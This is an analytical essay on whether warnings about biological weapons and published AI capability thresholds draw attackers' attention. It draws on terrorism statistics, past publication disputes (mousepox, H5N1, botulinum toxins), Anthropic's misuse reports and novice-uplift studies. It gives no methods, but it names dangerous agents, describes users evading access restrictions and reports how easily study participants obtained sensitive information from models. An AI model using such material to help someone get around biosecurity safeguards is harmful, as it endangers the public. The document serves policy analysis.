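Individual stories can't show how often terrorists use biological weapons. In 2022 Derrick Tin and colleagues searched the Global Terrorism Database, maintained by University of Maryland researchers, and found 33 attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. Together these caused 9 deaths and 806 injuries. The database contains more than 200,000 attacks in total, so about one in 6,000 was biological.

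That ratio makes it unlikely that warnings push large numbers of terrorists into biological attacks. It is weaker evidence about whether warnings interest terrorists in such attacks, because the database leaves out plots that never reached an attempt. Al-Qaeda's programme, which offers the best evidence of an attention hazard, would not appear in it.

After September 2001, the US government constantly warned about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and it went to war in Iraq partly on that ground. If public alarm were the main cause of interest in these weapons, the following two decades should have produced many more serious attempts. Bergen found that terrorists in this period produced only crude weapons of low lethality, most of them chemical. But governments were also hunting these groups far more aggressively than before, which could have offset any increase in interest caused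 by the warnings.

Hoaxes show a clearer response to publicity. The FBI told Congress in 1999 that it had opened 181 cases in 1998 over the threatened or actual use of weapons of mass destruction, up from 74 in 1997. Most of the increase came from biological cases, and the great majority of the threats were false. Thousands more hoaxes and false alarms followed the anthrax letters of 2001.

Warnings about a weapon can be expected to encourage hoaxes, because a hoaxer doesn't have to make anything. He needs only an envelope, some household powder and a public that already fears the weapon. The weapon's name is all the information he requires, and each new warning makes his threat more effective. Hoaxes cost money and frighten people, but they are not the harm that AI thresholds address, and it would be a mistake to treat a rise in them as evidence that more people are trying to build weapons.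 Leitenberg complained that officials made this mistake when they counted hoaxes as biological events. Warnings could then produce hoaxes, and the alarming statistics that resulted could justify further warnings.

The cause is uncertain even for hoaxes. Three months after Cohen's broadcast, the FBI arrested a man in Nevada over what it suspected was anthrax. The material turned out to be a harmless vaccine strain, but the story was national news. The 1998 rise in hoaxes followed both events, and yearly totals can't separate the effect of the official warning from that of the arrest.

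Researchers have measured this kind of influence much better in media coverage of suicide. In 2020 Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues combined studies of this coverage and found that suicides rose by about 13% in the period after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. When the reports mentioned the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%. People already knew these methods existed, so this is good evidence that attention alone can change what people do. The finding doesn't transfer easily to weapons, because the studies covered whole populations, the act required no scientific skill, and the reports described a death rather than warning about a danger.

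### How much a few cases can prove

Only two terrorist groups are known to have made a sustained effort to produce biological weapons, and warnings seem to have influenced one of them. Even if the two were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such groups that warnings influence would run from about 1% to 99%. Historians know about Zawahiri's reasons because a thief sold a computer to a journalist who could have its files translated. If someone else had bought it, the best evidence for attention hazards might have been lost, and similar evidence about other groups may have been lost the same way.

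People who write about the danger of warnings also tend to look for warnings that backfired. They seldom count the official speeches that no terrorist acted on. They often cite the Zawahiri message and the story about Ishii, partly because there are so few other examples.

The message is also weak evidence about the effect of any single statement. Zawahiri wrote that the enemy had expressed its concern repeatedly, so he was responding to many speeches and articles. Without Cohen's sugar demonstration, he might have picked up the same idea from somebody else a few months later. The idea was also less familiar in 1999 than it is in 2026, after a pandemic and years of headlines about AI and bioterrorism, so few would-be attackers can now be in the position he described.

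A warning can still make a familiar idea more believable. Bergen's article illustrates this unintentionally. Most of it is about how politicians exaggerated the danger of terrorists with such weapons after 2001, yet he thinks the danger from AI feels real rather than "politicized hype" because leaders of the AI industry are raising the alarm. If their warnings can persuade a scholar who has spent years documenting false alarms, they could presumably persuade someone who hopes the danger is real.

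The earlier calculation of displaced attackers showed that a warning can save lives if it leads people to give up deadlier methods for a hopeless one. Al-Qaeda, which warnings probably did influence, doesn't fit that description very well. It spent a few thousand dollars at first and two years of part-time effort on its failed programme, and still carried out the September 2001 attacks. Aum fits better, since the cult put years of scientific work and a great deal of money into weapons that killed far fewer people than it intended. But there is no good evidence that warnings led Aum to those weapons, and they probably didn't.

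### What AI users' requests reveal

AI developers can now see what people ask for while they are working, which earlier researchers could not. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used its Claude models for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

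None of the users seems to have been looking for an idea. Anthropic describes them as working scientists. One case began with a grant application for experiments at a military research institute and led investigators to a platform that served dozens of life scientists. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on a dangerous virus. In a third, a user drafted a complete grant application in about an hour for a laboratory associated with a state. The last two cases concerned toxins, and in both the researchers worked in state-supported programmes and described largely medical aims. Several users had disguised their location because Anthropic doesn't offer its models in their countries.

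Anthropic could not establish what the scientists intended, and it doesn't claim that any of them meant harm. The same experiments can serve a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic also said the scientists might not know what their work is for, as in the Soviet programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. It reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

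Nothing in the five accounts indicates that a public warning prompted the work. Some of the users had seen warnings, since the scientists in one of the toxin cases cited papers on how their methods could be misused, but specialists would come across such papers in their normal reading. The users had their own laboratories, grants and research questions, and they turned to Claude for help with data, experimental design and writing. This fits the second view, that people skilled enough to use an idea have already thought of it.

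The report contains little evidence about unskilled people, who matter most to the first view. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical. It also regards openly stated malice as a sign of an unsophisticated user, and expects its safeguards to stop such requests. Someone who read a headline about AI and bioterrorism, asked Claude a crude question and got a refusal would not have appeared in the report.

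Anthropic's account is also more specific than its thresholds. Anthropic says it withheld the specific agents and techniques involved, but three of the five case studies identify a virus or family of viruses and describe in general terms which properties the scientists were studying or hoped to change. Presumably it meant that it withheld strains and methods. Readers still learn which lines of research attract state-linked scientists, and on the first view the scientists' interest is an endorsement by experts.

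The company's records could help answer the question that the history leaves open. A developer could count the weapons-related requests its systems block each week, and check whether the number rises after it announces that a model has reached a threshold or after a newspaper reports a warning. A rise would be hard to interpret, because curious readers, journalists and people testing the safeguards would add to the count, as hoaxers added to the FBI's. But if a developer found no rise after several well-publicised announcements, it would have better evidence than any so far from Kabul or Geneva.

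## What disputes over publishing biology research showed

Terrorists rarely record where their ideas came from, but scientists, editors and officials have argued publicly about whether particular papers would give terrorists ideas. Four of these disputes help test a claim by Lewis and colleagues that late attempts to keep a finding secret can backfire, because the dispute publicises the finding and shows which approaches experts fear. Lewis and colleagues did not support this claim with counts of news stories or citations, so most of the evidence comes from the order of events, especially how much the public already knew when someone first tried to keep the finding secret.

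### The mousepox paper, 2001

Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations modified the mousepox virus and found that the new version killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary one. Mousepox is not a human disease, but it is related to smallpox, which killed more people in the twentieth century than all of that century's wars. People feared that somebody could modify the smallpox virus in the same way to defeat the vaccine.

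People disagreed about how much of this was new. Another group at the same institution published a response titled "Creation of killer poxvirus could have been predicted", and argued that the team should not have tried the experiment. If the result was predictable, a good poxvirus specialist could already have worked it out, and the paper mainly informed people without that expertise.

New Scientist ran the headline "Killer mousepox virus raises bioterror fears" in January 2001, and the *Journal of Virology* published the paper in full the following month. According to Lewis and colleagues, the Australian government thought publication was safer largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous the result could be. That is a good reason to name the danger, but a warning without the methods would have served the same purpose.

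Some critics thought the mousepox paper could only do harm. Other experts credited it with showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough against smallpox and with prompting work on drugs. The case became a standard example in biosecurity, and the Fink report discussed it in 2004 when it set out its seven experiments of concern. The finding became famous even though no one tried to suppress it, so secrecy probably doesn't explain all the publicity in the later disputes.

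### Botulinum toxin in milk, 2005

In April 2005 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* accepted a paper by Lawrence Wein, a business professor at Stanford University, and his graduate student Yifan Liu. They had modelled mathematically what might happen if a terrorist put botulinum toxin, a powerful nerve poison, into the American milk supply. The journal gave reporters advance copies and planned to publish it at the end of May.

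The government seems to have learned of the paper from the press. According to *Feds*, a news report preserved on a mailing list, reporters who had downloaded the paper asked the Food and Drug Administration for comment, and the agency alerted its parent department, Health and Human Services. Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary there, then wrote to the Academy asking it not to publish. He called the paper a "road map for terrorists". BioSpace's *Agency Delays Publishing Scientific Paper* reported that the Academy agreed to "take another look".

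The two sides disagreed about whether terrorists could learn anything from the paper. Simonson objected to how much detail it gave about vulnerable parts of the milk industry. According to *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005), the paper's authors and Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, replied that much of the information was easy to find on the internet. Both sides could have been right, because a paper that gathers scattered public facts and calculates which matter most saves an attacker that work, which is the harm Bostrom described. Of the four cases, this one comes closest to a pure attention hazard, because the paper reported no laboratory discovery.

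Simonson's request came too late to keep the idea secret. Reporters already had the paper, and on 30 May The New York Times printed an opinion article by Wein describing the scenario. The National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* says that this article started the debate and that the delay to the paper then intensified it. Simonson mainly added official support for the claim that the scenario was dangerous, and his phrase "road map for terrorists" gave journalists a second story about the paper.

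Wein may also have endorsed a poor plan. Milton Leitenberg, who had accused American officials of provoking terrorists' interest in biological weapons, reviewed the unpublished paper with George Smith when it was already circulating widely. They concluded that Wein may have overstated the consequences by a factor of one billion, according to the FAS Project on Government Secrecy (2005). A correction that large is itself somewhat suspect, but they at least gave readers reasons to think the attack would be difficult. The New York Times declined their reply because it did not publish rebuttals on its opinion page.

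Some scientists who had read the paper wanted its critics to rebut it rather than censor it. A published rebuttal might have made the idea less attractive to a terrorist, whereas the department's intervention suggested that the government believed the paper's alarming account.

The journal published the paper on 28 June, four weeks late and "as originally accepted", McCook reported in *PNAS publishes bioterror paper, after all*. In an accompanying editorial, Alberts argued that openly publishing analysis of terrorism can make the country safer. The department still disagreed. According to Fox News' *Terrorists May Target Milk Supply*, it had told the Academy that the consequences could be dire and that the department would have to deal with them.

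So the department drew more attention to the paper and delayed it by only four weeks. It might have used that time to protect the milk supply, but Wein complained that he had seen neither government nor industry move to guard against deliberate contamination. He wanted public pressure on both, so some of the publicity was intentional. Alberts also suggested that a new federal committee, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, study the case. The board was due to hold its first meeting two days after the paper appeared, and six years later it handled a much harder case.

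### The H5N1 papers, 2011–12

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals. The virus rarely infected people, but about 60% of those known to be infected had died. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had reached a similar conclusion through a different experiment. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

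Other virologists already knew the methods, but not whether H5N1 could spread between mammals at all, so the most important new information was a conclusion that fits into one sentence. Fouchier announced it before the board reviewed anything. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that he described the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". An anonymous online timeline, *H5N1*, dates reports in Scientific American and New Scientist to the same month, before US officials asked the board for its advice.

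The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the research, said on 20 December 2011 that the board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the statement. A month later, the NIH said the board had recommended against publishing the manuscripts "in full". Lewis and colleagues seem to have missed the words "in full", and they overstate the recommendation when they write that the board recommended that the papers not be published.

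The difference matters to the dispute over naming because the board wanted the public to know about the danger and objected only to instructions for creating it. In Bostrom's terms, the board accepted an idea hazard to limit a data hazard.

Its recommendation was unanimous but not binding. In January 2012 the members explained it in *Science*, calling the magnitude of the risk of harm "unusually high" and their advice unprecedented in the life sciences. They asked whether someone could use the knowledge to cause a pandemic deadlier than the 1918 influenza. An attacker who had never followed virology could learn from that article that 22 experts considered this line of research exceptionally dangerous. The general press also raised the alarm. A New York Times editorial warned of "an engineered doomsday", according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*.

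The plan to redact the papers would have withheld details that scientists monitoring bird flu needed. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 participants to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted papers under strict security. Some observed that a knowledgeable scientist could easily work out what was missing, since the methods were familiar. There was also no practical way to give the details to legitimate researchers around the world while keeping them confidential. The group concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers because the public health need was too urgent.

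On 29 and 30 March the board met again to consider revised manuscripts. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further scientific review and revision.

The majority changed its advice partly because it judged that the revised papers would not enable anyone to misuse the research in the near term. New information also suggested that the findings could help health officials monitor the virus, and members worried that other countries would stop cooperating if they thought the United States was keeping useful health information to itself. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse. They also doubted that the findings would bring much immediate benefit, because existing surveillance was too slow to detect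 a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

Board members disagreed about what had changed their colleagues' minds. Ken Berns said in *One Study, Two Paths* that "they couldn't make redaction work", since no agency was willing to distribute the details. CTV News reported Michael Osterholm's complaint that the March meeting was "one-sided" and designed to produce its eventual result. The manuscripts, the evidence and the practical options had all changed since December, so the vote is poor evidence that the board's original fear was mistaken.

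The majority's explanation of why the revised papers were safe enough to print created a small attention hazard of its own, because it described in general terms what further information would have made them more dangerous. The board could hardly have justified its reversal without saying something similar.

The Secretary of Health and Human Services accepted the new advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in its issue of 22 June. Influenza researchers had announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work in January, but it lasted until early 2013. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* reports that papers describing similar experiments appeared afterwards. Those papers show that scientists remained interested in the subject, but not that the dispute caused their interest or that anyone with hostile aims shared it.

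The dispute also attracted officials' attention. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* describes how the board proposed a system in 2007 for overseeing research that people could misuse, then waited for the government to respond. The government issued an oversight policy on 29 March 2012, the day the board met to reconsider the papers.

### Botulinum toxin H, 2013

In October 2013 a team led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health announced what seemed to be the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years. They found it in a sample from a sick baby, called it type H, and reported that no available antitoxin could neutralise it. The US government already stockpiled antitoxins against the known types in case of a terrorist attack.

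GBH's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) reports that Arnon, after consulting experts at several federal agencies, asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to leave the botulinum toxin's genetic sequence out of his team's papers. The editors agreed, so no outside official had to intervene. They explained that nobody had yet developed an antitoxin. The Scientist's *Secret Botulism Paper Published* describes this as the first time such a paper had appeared without the DNA sequence.

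The researchers released their most frightening claim, that they had found a new botulinum toxin with no antidote, and withheld information that only a skilled person could have used. The omission made the discovery more newsworthy. WKNO's *Why Scientists Held Back Details On A Unique Botulinum Toxin* (2013) mentions the withheld details before the toxin in its headline.

Fouchier thought the team could have delayed publication until an antitoxin existed. "Why rush now?" he asked, in an article by the health reporter Helen Branswell. David Hooper, the journal's deputy editor, replied that the finding was important enough that scientists should know about it. Scientific American reported that an official at the California health department argued that an antitoxin would require work by many partners, and that even partial publication would speed it up.

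Fouchier's proposal would have created less of an attention hazard, since terrorists cannot get ideas from an unpublished paper. But waiting for an antitoxin would have been a mistake because, unknown to either side, an effective one already existed. In June 2015, researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the University of Wisconsin reported that existing antitoxin could block the toxin, according to CIDRAP. Their finding removed the editors' reason for withholding the sequence.

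For about 20 months, the published account exaggerated the danger, while restricted access to the toxin and its sequence made it harder for other laboratories to check. Lewis and colleagues point out that the restrictions also limited the number of groups that could work on countermeasures. The error came to light after other laboratories received strains of the organism. Lewis and colleagues thought faster checking might have justified at least limited disclosure, since they considered the toxin a potential weapon of terror rather than a threat to civilisation. They set a higher bar for publishing the mousepox result because a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus could be catastrophic.

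In a commentary published with the new findings, the geneticist Paul Keim wrote that it is unethical to impede research competitors for personal, professional or commercial motives. A scientist who withholds a sequence for security reasons also gains an advantage over rival laboratories, and outsiders can't easily tell whether security or competition mattered more.

### Whether secrecy caused the publicity

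The order of events gives Lewis and colleagues' claim only partial support.

| Dispute | What the public knew before anyone sought secrecy | What the attempt at secrecy added | What readers never got, or got late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox | Nobody sought secrecy | Nothing | Nothing |
| Botulinum in milk | Little, though reporters had the paper | An official warning and a second news story | The paper, for four weeks |
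| H5N1 | The main conclusion | A unanimous warning from experts and months of debate | The papers, for several months |
| Toxin H | Nothing | A more striking headline | The genetic sequence |

Late attempts to keep the milk and H5N1 papers secret failed to prevent their publication and probably increased the publicity in both cases. Some of that publicity came from Wein and Fouchier, who were already describing their work to large audiences. The evidence is stronger that the attempts revealed what experts feared. Simonson and the H5N1 board each explained why they thought the research could help an attacker, in memorable terms that people who had never read the papers could understand.

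Toxin H fits the claim less well. Arnon's team decided to withhold the sequence before publication, without pressure from a public dispute, yet the omission still made news. This suggests that how visible secrecy is can matter as much as when it begins. If the team had waited without announcing anything, as Fouchier suggested, the press would have had no omission to report.

A fair test of whether attempts at secrecy draw attention to a finding would compare similar findings, only some of which anyone tried to keep secret. This is difficult because the findings that look most dangerous attract both journalists and would-be censors. Citation counts don't solve this problem, because a paper has no citations before it appears to compare with later ones, and a later citation may come from a vaccine researcher or a critic of the experiment.

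The known disputes are also a biased sample, because no dispute follows when an editor quietly persuades an author to remove a paragraph. Lewis and colleagues mention stories about researchers who got surprising and potentially dangerous results, destroyed their virus stocks and published nothing. If those stories are true, early secrecy may have worked several times without anyone outside the laboratory noticing.

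A case unrelated to biology provides better data on attention. In April 2013, French intelligence officers pressed a volunteer to delete the French Wikipedia article about a military radio station. Another editor restored it, and the dispute made the obscure article the most viewed page on the site, with more than 120,000 views in a weekend. This shows that trying to suppress information after it has been published can greatly increase attention to it, but most of those visitors presumably came to read about the dispute and did not intend to harm the station.

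No attack is publicly known to have used any of the four findings, but that doesn't show that the risk was small. Even if each finding had carried a 50% chance of leading to an attack, there would have been about a 6% chance of seeing none. Someone may also have become interested without carrying out an attack, as al-Qaeda's leaders did with biological weapons.

The benefits of attention, such as the work on smallpox drugs and the new oversight policy for H5N1, are easier to see than the harms. Officials and scientists announce what they do in response, but a terrorist who has found a promising idea has good reason to keep it secret. A list of known consequences will therefore make publicity look safer than it is.

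### How far the parallel with AI thresholds goes

The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity mainly feared that someone would repeat the experiments in the H5N1 papers. The thresholds published by OpenAI and Anthropic contain no methods, so no one can use them to repeat an experiment. Developers who publish thresholds but keep test questions private already do roughly what the board first recommended, which was to state the danger and omit the details.

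The board's decision in December 2011 gives some support for publishing thresholds, because it unanimously favoured publishing a new and alarming conclusion, whereas OpenAI's threshold for helping novices repeats a familiar concern. But the board wanted governments to prepare for the possibility that H5N1 would become contagious in nature. The case for publishing an AI threshold rests more on holding a company to its promises, so the board's judgement doesn't automatically apply.

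A developer's announcement that its model has reached a threshold is more like the H5N1 conclusion, since both report that something once uncertain is possible. A threshold that identifies one decisive obstacle is more like Wein and Liu's milk paper. That paper also relied largely on public information, and Simonson objected to it because it showed which parts of a system were vulnerable.

Redaction failed in 2012 because scientists who monitored H5N1 worked in many countries and no agency would take responsibility for sending them the missing details. This practical problem should be smaller for AI developers, who may need to share their sensitive tests with only a few evaluators and government bodies. Anthropic has already given METR the full text of a redacted report, so controlled access is possible at least on a small scale.

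Developers that have already published their thresholds would still have trouble making them secret. If OpenAI removed its category for novel biological threats while rewriting its framework, journalists could compare the old and new versions and report the removal. That would draw attention to the category, and OpenAI could not recall the copies people had saved.

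## What defenders and the public lose when a capability goes unnamed

Deleting a category from a safety policy would also hamper many people who mean no harm. Biologists, companies, evaluators, legislators and ordinary readers all use the names of dangerous capabilities, though some need far more detail than others.

### Who uses the names

Companies that make DNA to order and officials who oversee laboratory safety mostly see requests that look like normal science. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that an AI system that can identify a harmful biological mechanism may also be able to identify a therapy, and argues that rules should not depend solely on scientific field or terminology. Picking out the worrying requests therefore requires knowing which results would be dangerous.

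People who build specialised AI tools for biology need the same knowledge, and many seem not to act on it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. It also cites a study in which 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so their makers can't withdraw them. A developer who has never heard that a capability is dangerous has no reason to test for it. Making the names better known would not solve the whole problem, though, because some of these developers presumably knew the dangers and published anyway.

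Large AI companies can also learn from one another's failures. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological misuse had not covered its contractors' conversations for eleven months. According to The Next Web, the company said it publishes such failures partly to prompt other developers to check for the same gaps. Anthropic had fixed the problem in April, so the disclosure gave other companies something to look for without revealing a gap that attackers could still exploit at Anthropic.

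Evaluators need the most specific names. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describe how their organisation, which builds biological tests for AI models, has moved from asking whether a model knows biology towards asking whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. Any textbook can supply questions for the first kind of test, but for the second, evaluators have to decide which obstacles currently stop people and then find out whether a model removes them. To do this they must name particular steps, and the worry about directing attackers is strongest for names that specific.

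Legislators can usually impose duties using broad categories of risk. Anthropic's proposed framework for regulating AI, for example, lists biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Spending is harder to justify in such broad terms. Powered respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost about $40 billion at $500 each, and a legislator asked to pay for them will want to know why ordinary masks wouldn't be enough.

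Outsiders also need names to judge whether a developer has kept its word. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' policies and gives OpenAI 63% for how it classifies known risks and NVIDIA 50% for sharing information with other developers and authorities. Nobody could produce such scores if the companies kept their categories private. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue that the public also needs to know what companies' tests measure, how the companies run them and how the results affect decisions. Anthropic raised its threshold for novel weapons, and readers noticed only because both versions were public.

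### Two studies of novices

In February 2026, two groups published studies of whether AI helps beginners with biology that could be misused. Both studies mainly tested models from 2025 but got rather different results.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, covered 57 novices and eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten participants without scientific training alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one longer task under one of those two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks, and those with AI could use several leading models at once.

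Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two accuracy rates is closer to 3.5. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favor the novices.

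AI made no measurable difference on one set of tasks. Participants had received the key published paper in advance, and the researchers suspect this reduced the AI's advantage, though they also reported mistakes in how they ran that test. If they are right, pointing a novice to the right source can replace much of what a language model offers. That gives some support to the worry that naming a capability directs attention to it, but participants received a specific paper, and no company's threshold cites one.

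The researchers classed their own paper as a potential attention hazard but published it under a principle they call "informed openness". They wanted it to inform safeguards and to warn biosecurity specialists before the capability became ubiquitous.

Their most sensitive finding concerns the models' safeguards. In the abstract, they write that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. In the body, they write only that these participants gave no indication of difficulty, a weaker claim because it would include anyone who didn't mention the subject. The number would encourage an attacker, but a regulator would need it when deciding whether to demand stronger safeguards.

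*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into a group of 77 with AI and the internet and a group of 76 with only the internet. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together modelled making a virus, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The AI models ran without their usual safety filters.

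Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. Chance could easily produce a difference this small. Participants with AI did get further, with more of them reaching 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and they did somewhat better at one routine task. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

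So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

A board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the trial and approved publication. One board member represented the Frontier Model Forum, a funder whose member companies sell the models under test and would presumably welcome a result showing little danger. But Hong and colleagues registered the trial's main outcome before the participants began, so nobody could later replace it unnoticed with a more convenient one.

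Together, the two studies show that in 2025 AI helped beginners much more with answering questions on a computer than with laboratory work. A regulator who saw only the first study might conclude that AI has already removed the expertise barrier, and one who saw only the second might conclude that AI hardly matters.

### Whether a null result puts attackers off

If an alarming announcement can make a weapon more attractive, a disappointing trial might make it less attractive. Leitenberg criticized American officials largely for making biological weapons sound easy, whereas Hong and colleagues' trial makes the work sound hard.

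This result should change an attacker's mind only modestly. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that AI doubles a beginner's odds of success and that it does nothing. If AI did double them, a trial with a 36% chance of detecting this would miss it 64% of the time. If AI did nothing, the trial would show no significant difference about 95% of the time, assuming the usual 5% false-alarm rate. Reading that there was no significant difference should therefore lower his belief in the doubling from 50% to about 40%, and a little further because the AI group did slightly worse than the other.

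The low success rate in both groups is probably more discouraging. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, even though they were given a laboratory, materials and eight weeks of paid time, and didn't have to join the separate tasks into one project. Someone who had expected a chatbot to do most of the work might give up after reading this. A more determined reader might notice that nine beginners succeeded, five of them without AI.

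Any discouragement also fades as models improve. Bengio and colleagues observe that earlier studies finding little or no benefit from AI quickly became outdated. An attacker reading the trial in late 2026 has good reason to expect more help from newer models, especially since Anthropic now treats several of its models as able to help people make known weapons.

Researchers also cannot publish only the results that would discourage attackers, because readers would learn to treat silence as a sign that a model had proved dangerous, as in the unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom described. A null result is credible when researchers commit to publishing whatever they find, but some of those findings will encourage attackers.

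Reassurance can also mislead defenders. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that developers may wrongly conclude their models are safe if they count on tacit knowledge as a barrier or use poor benchmarks. They challenge the importance of tacit knowledge partly by citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. Success with explosives is weak evidence about biology, but the warning about complacency still holds. A legislator who reads that AI doesn't help novices may drop a safeguard that the next model makes necessary.

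A published null result can therefore lower a capability's appeal, though probably not by much or for long. This is an inference, since neither group of researchers measured how attackers responded.

### What secrecy does to the evidence

Both studies used substitutes for the thing people fear, and Bengio and colleagues explain why this is common. Researchers who test whether AI helps with weapons, or who publish their results, may inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. The findings can also be information hazards. Researchers therefore often use similar but harmless procedures, like the stand-in virus in the laboratory trial, and must then guess how well the results carry over. Governments also classify much of the relevant data, particularly on what other states do with AI.

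Some developers also withhold test results entirely because they are sensitive, and the rest report them in varying detail. Bengio and colleagues conclude that existing evaluations could underestimate or overestimate the risk. This weakens the case for secrecy as the cautious choice, because a government that doesn't know which way the estimates are wrong may regulate too little or too much. But more openness about names would not fix all of this, since the legal limits on weapons research would remain.

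Some biosecurity researchers in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, say that fear of information hazards has made junior people defer to senior ones without understanding their reasons. Senior people disagree about what is too dangerous to discuss, and they can't always explain a decision without revealing the information. Newcomers then settle on a short list of projects that everyone considers safe to talk about, such as better protective equipment. One sceptic asked what the danger was supposed to be and got no details, even after he suggested that the researchers ask a government health agency for an independent opinion on their concerns.

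The critics also say this secrecy weakens policy work. An adviser who recommends an expensive measure but won't fully explain why sounds evasive, and officials outside the movement have become suspicious.

These are anecdotes, and others in the field attribute part of the secrecy to more ordinary causes, such as lack of time to write things up and delicate relations with donors. Still, the laboratory trial shows why unexamined expert opinion is risky. Hong and colleagues report that subject experts and successful forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, far above the actual rates. Experts had also misjudged how hard beginners would find some of the tasks. If a small group had kept these beliefs to itself, it could have gone on designing safeguards around them. The exaggerated belief in the danger of botulinum toxin H likewise lasted longer because few laboratories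 could check it.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that exceptions for information hazards can become a cover for withholding information selectively, and proposes requiring a committee to approve each restriction. The committee would include a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and, normally, an outside expert in the subject. The dangerous content would stay secret, but people could contest the decision to withhold it.

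This would make it harder for a researcher to hide an embarrassing result by calling it hazardous. It would reduce deference less if the outside experts came from the same small circle. A public register of the decisions could also show attackers what to look for, as labelled redactions can, so its entries would have to be vague.

### What readers could check about Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. The accompanying *System Card* (2026) concludes that Mythos 5.1 doesn't cross CB-2, the threshold for functionally replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. Outside reviewers working from the published evidence agreed that the model was unlikely to cross the threshold, but thought the evidence insufficient for future models.

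Because Anthropic named the capability, readers could check much of its assessment. They knew the definition of CB-2, the kinds of tests Anthropic used and the scale experts used to rate the model. They also knew the weaknesses that led to Anthropic's conclusion, including a lack of novel ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Describing those weaknesses probably discourages attackers more than it helps them.

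The rating scale ran from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, to 4, for the rare insights of a world-leading expert. Nobody gave the model a 4. Biology experts gave it a median of 2. Two of the three chemistry experts rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. Even a reader who knows nothing about chemical weapons can see that such divided ratings from three people are a weak basis for a judgment about catastrophe.

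One result in the published evidence is also in tension with Anthropic's conclusion. In one exercise, five biologists each worked with someone skilled in using AI to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed that generalists had largely overcome the expertise gap in this scenario. The exercise doesn't show that the model can replace a weapons specialist, because defending crops is a different task and the specialists kept a modest advantage. But a reader who knows that CB-2 is about replacing scarce experts can see why the exercise matters and ask Anthropic to explain the result.

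The outside reviewers raised a similar doubt about an automated test in which the model competed with human specialists on a biological design task. They thought the specialists might have had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test might understate what the model could do. They couldn't tell because Anthropic hadn't shown how the score changed when the model had more computing power.

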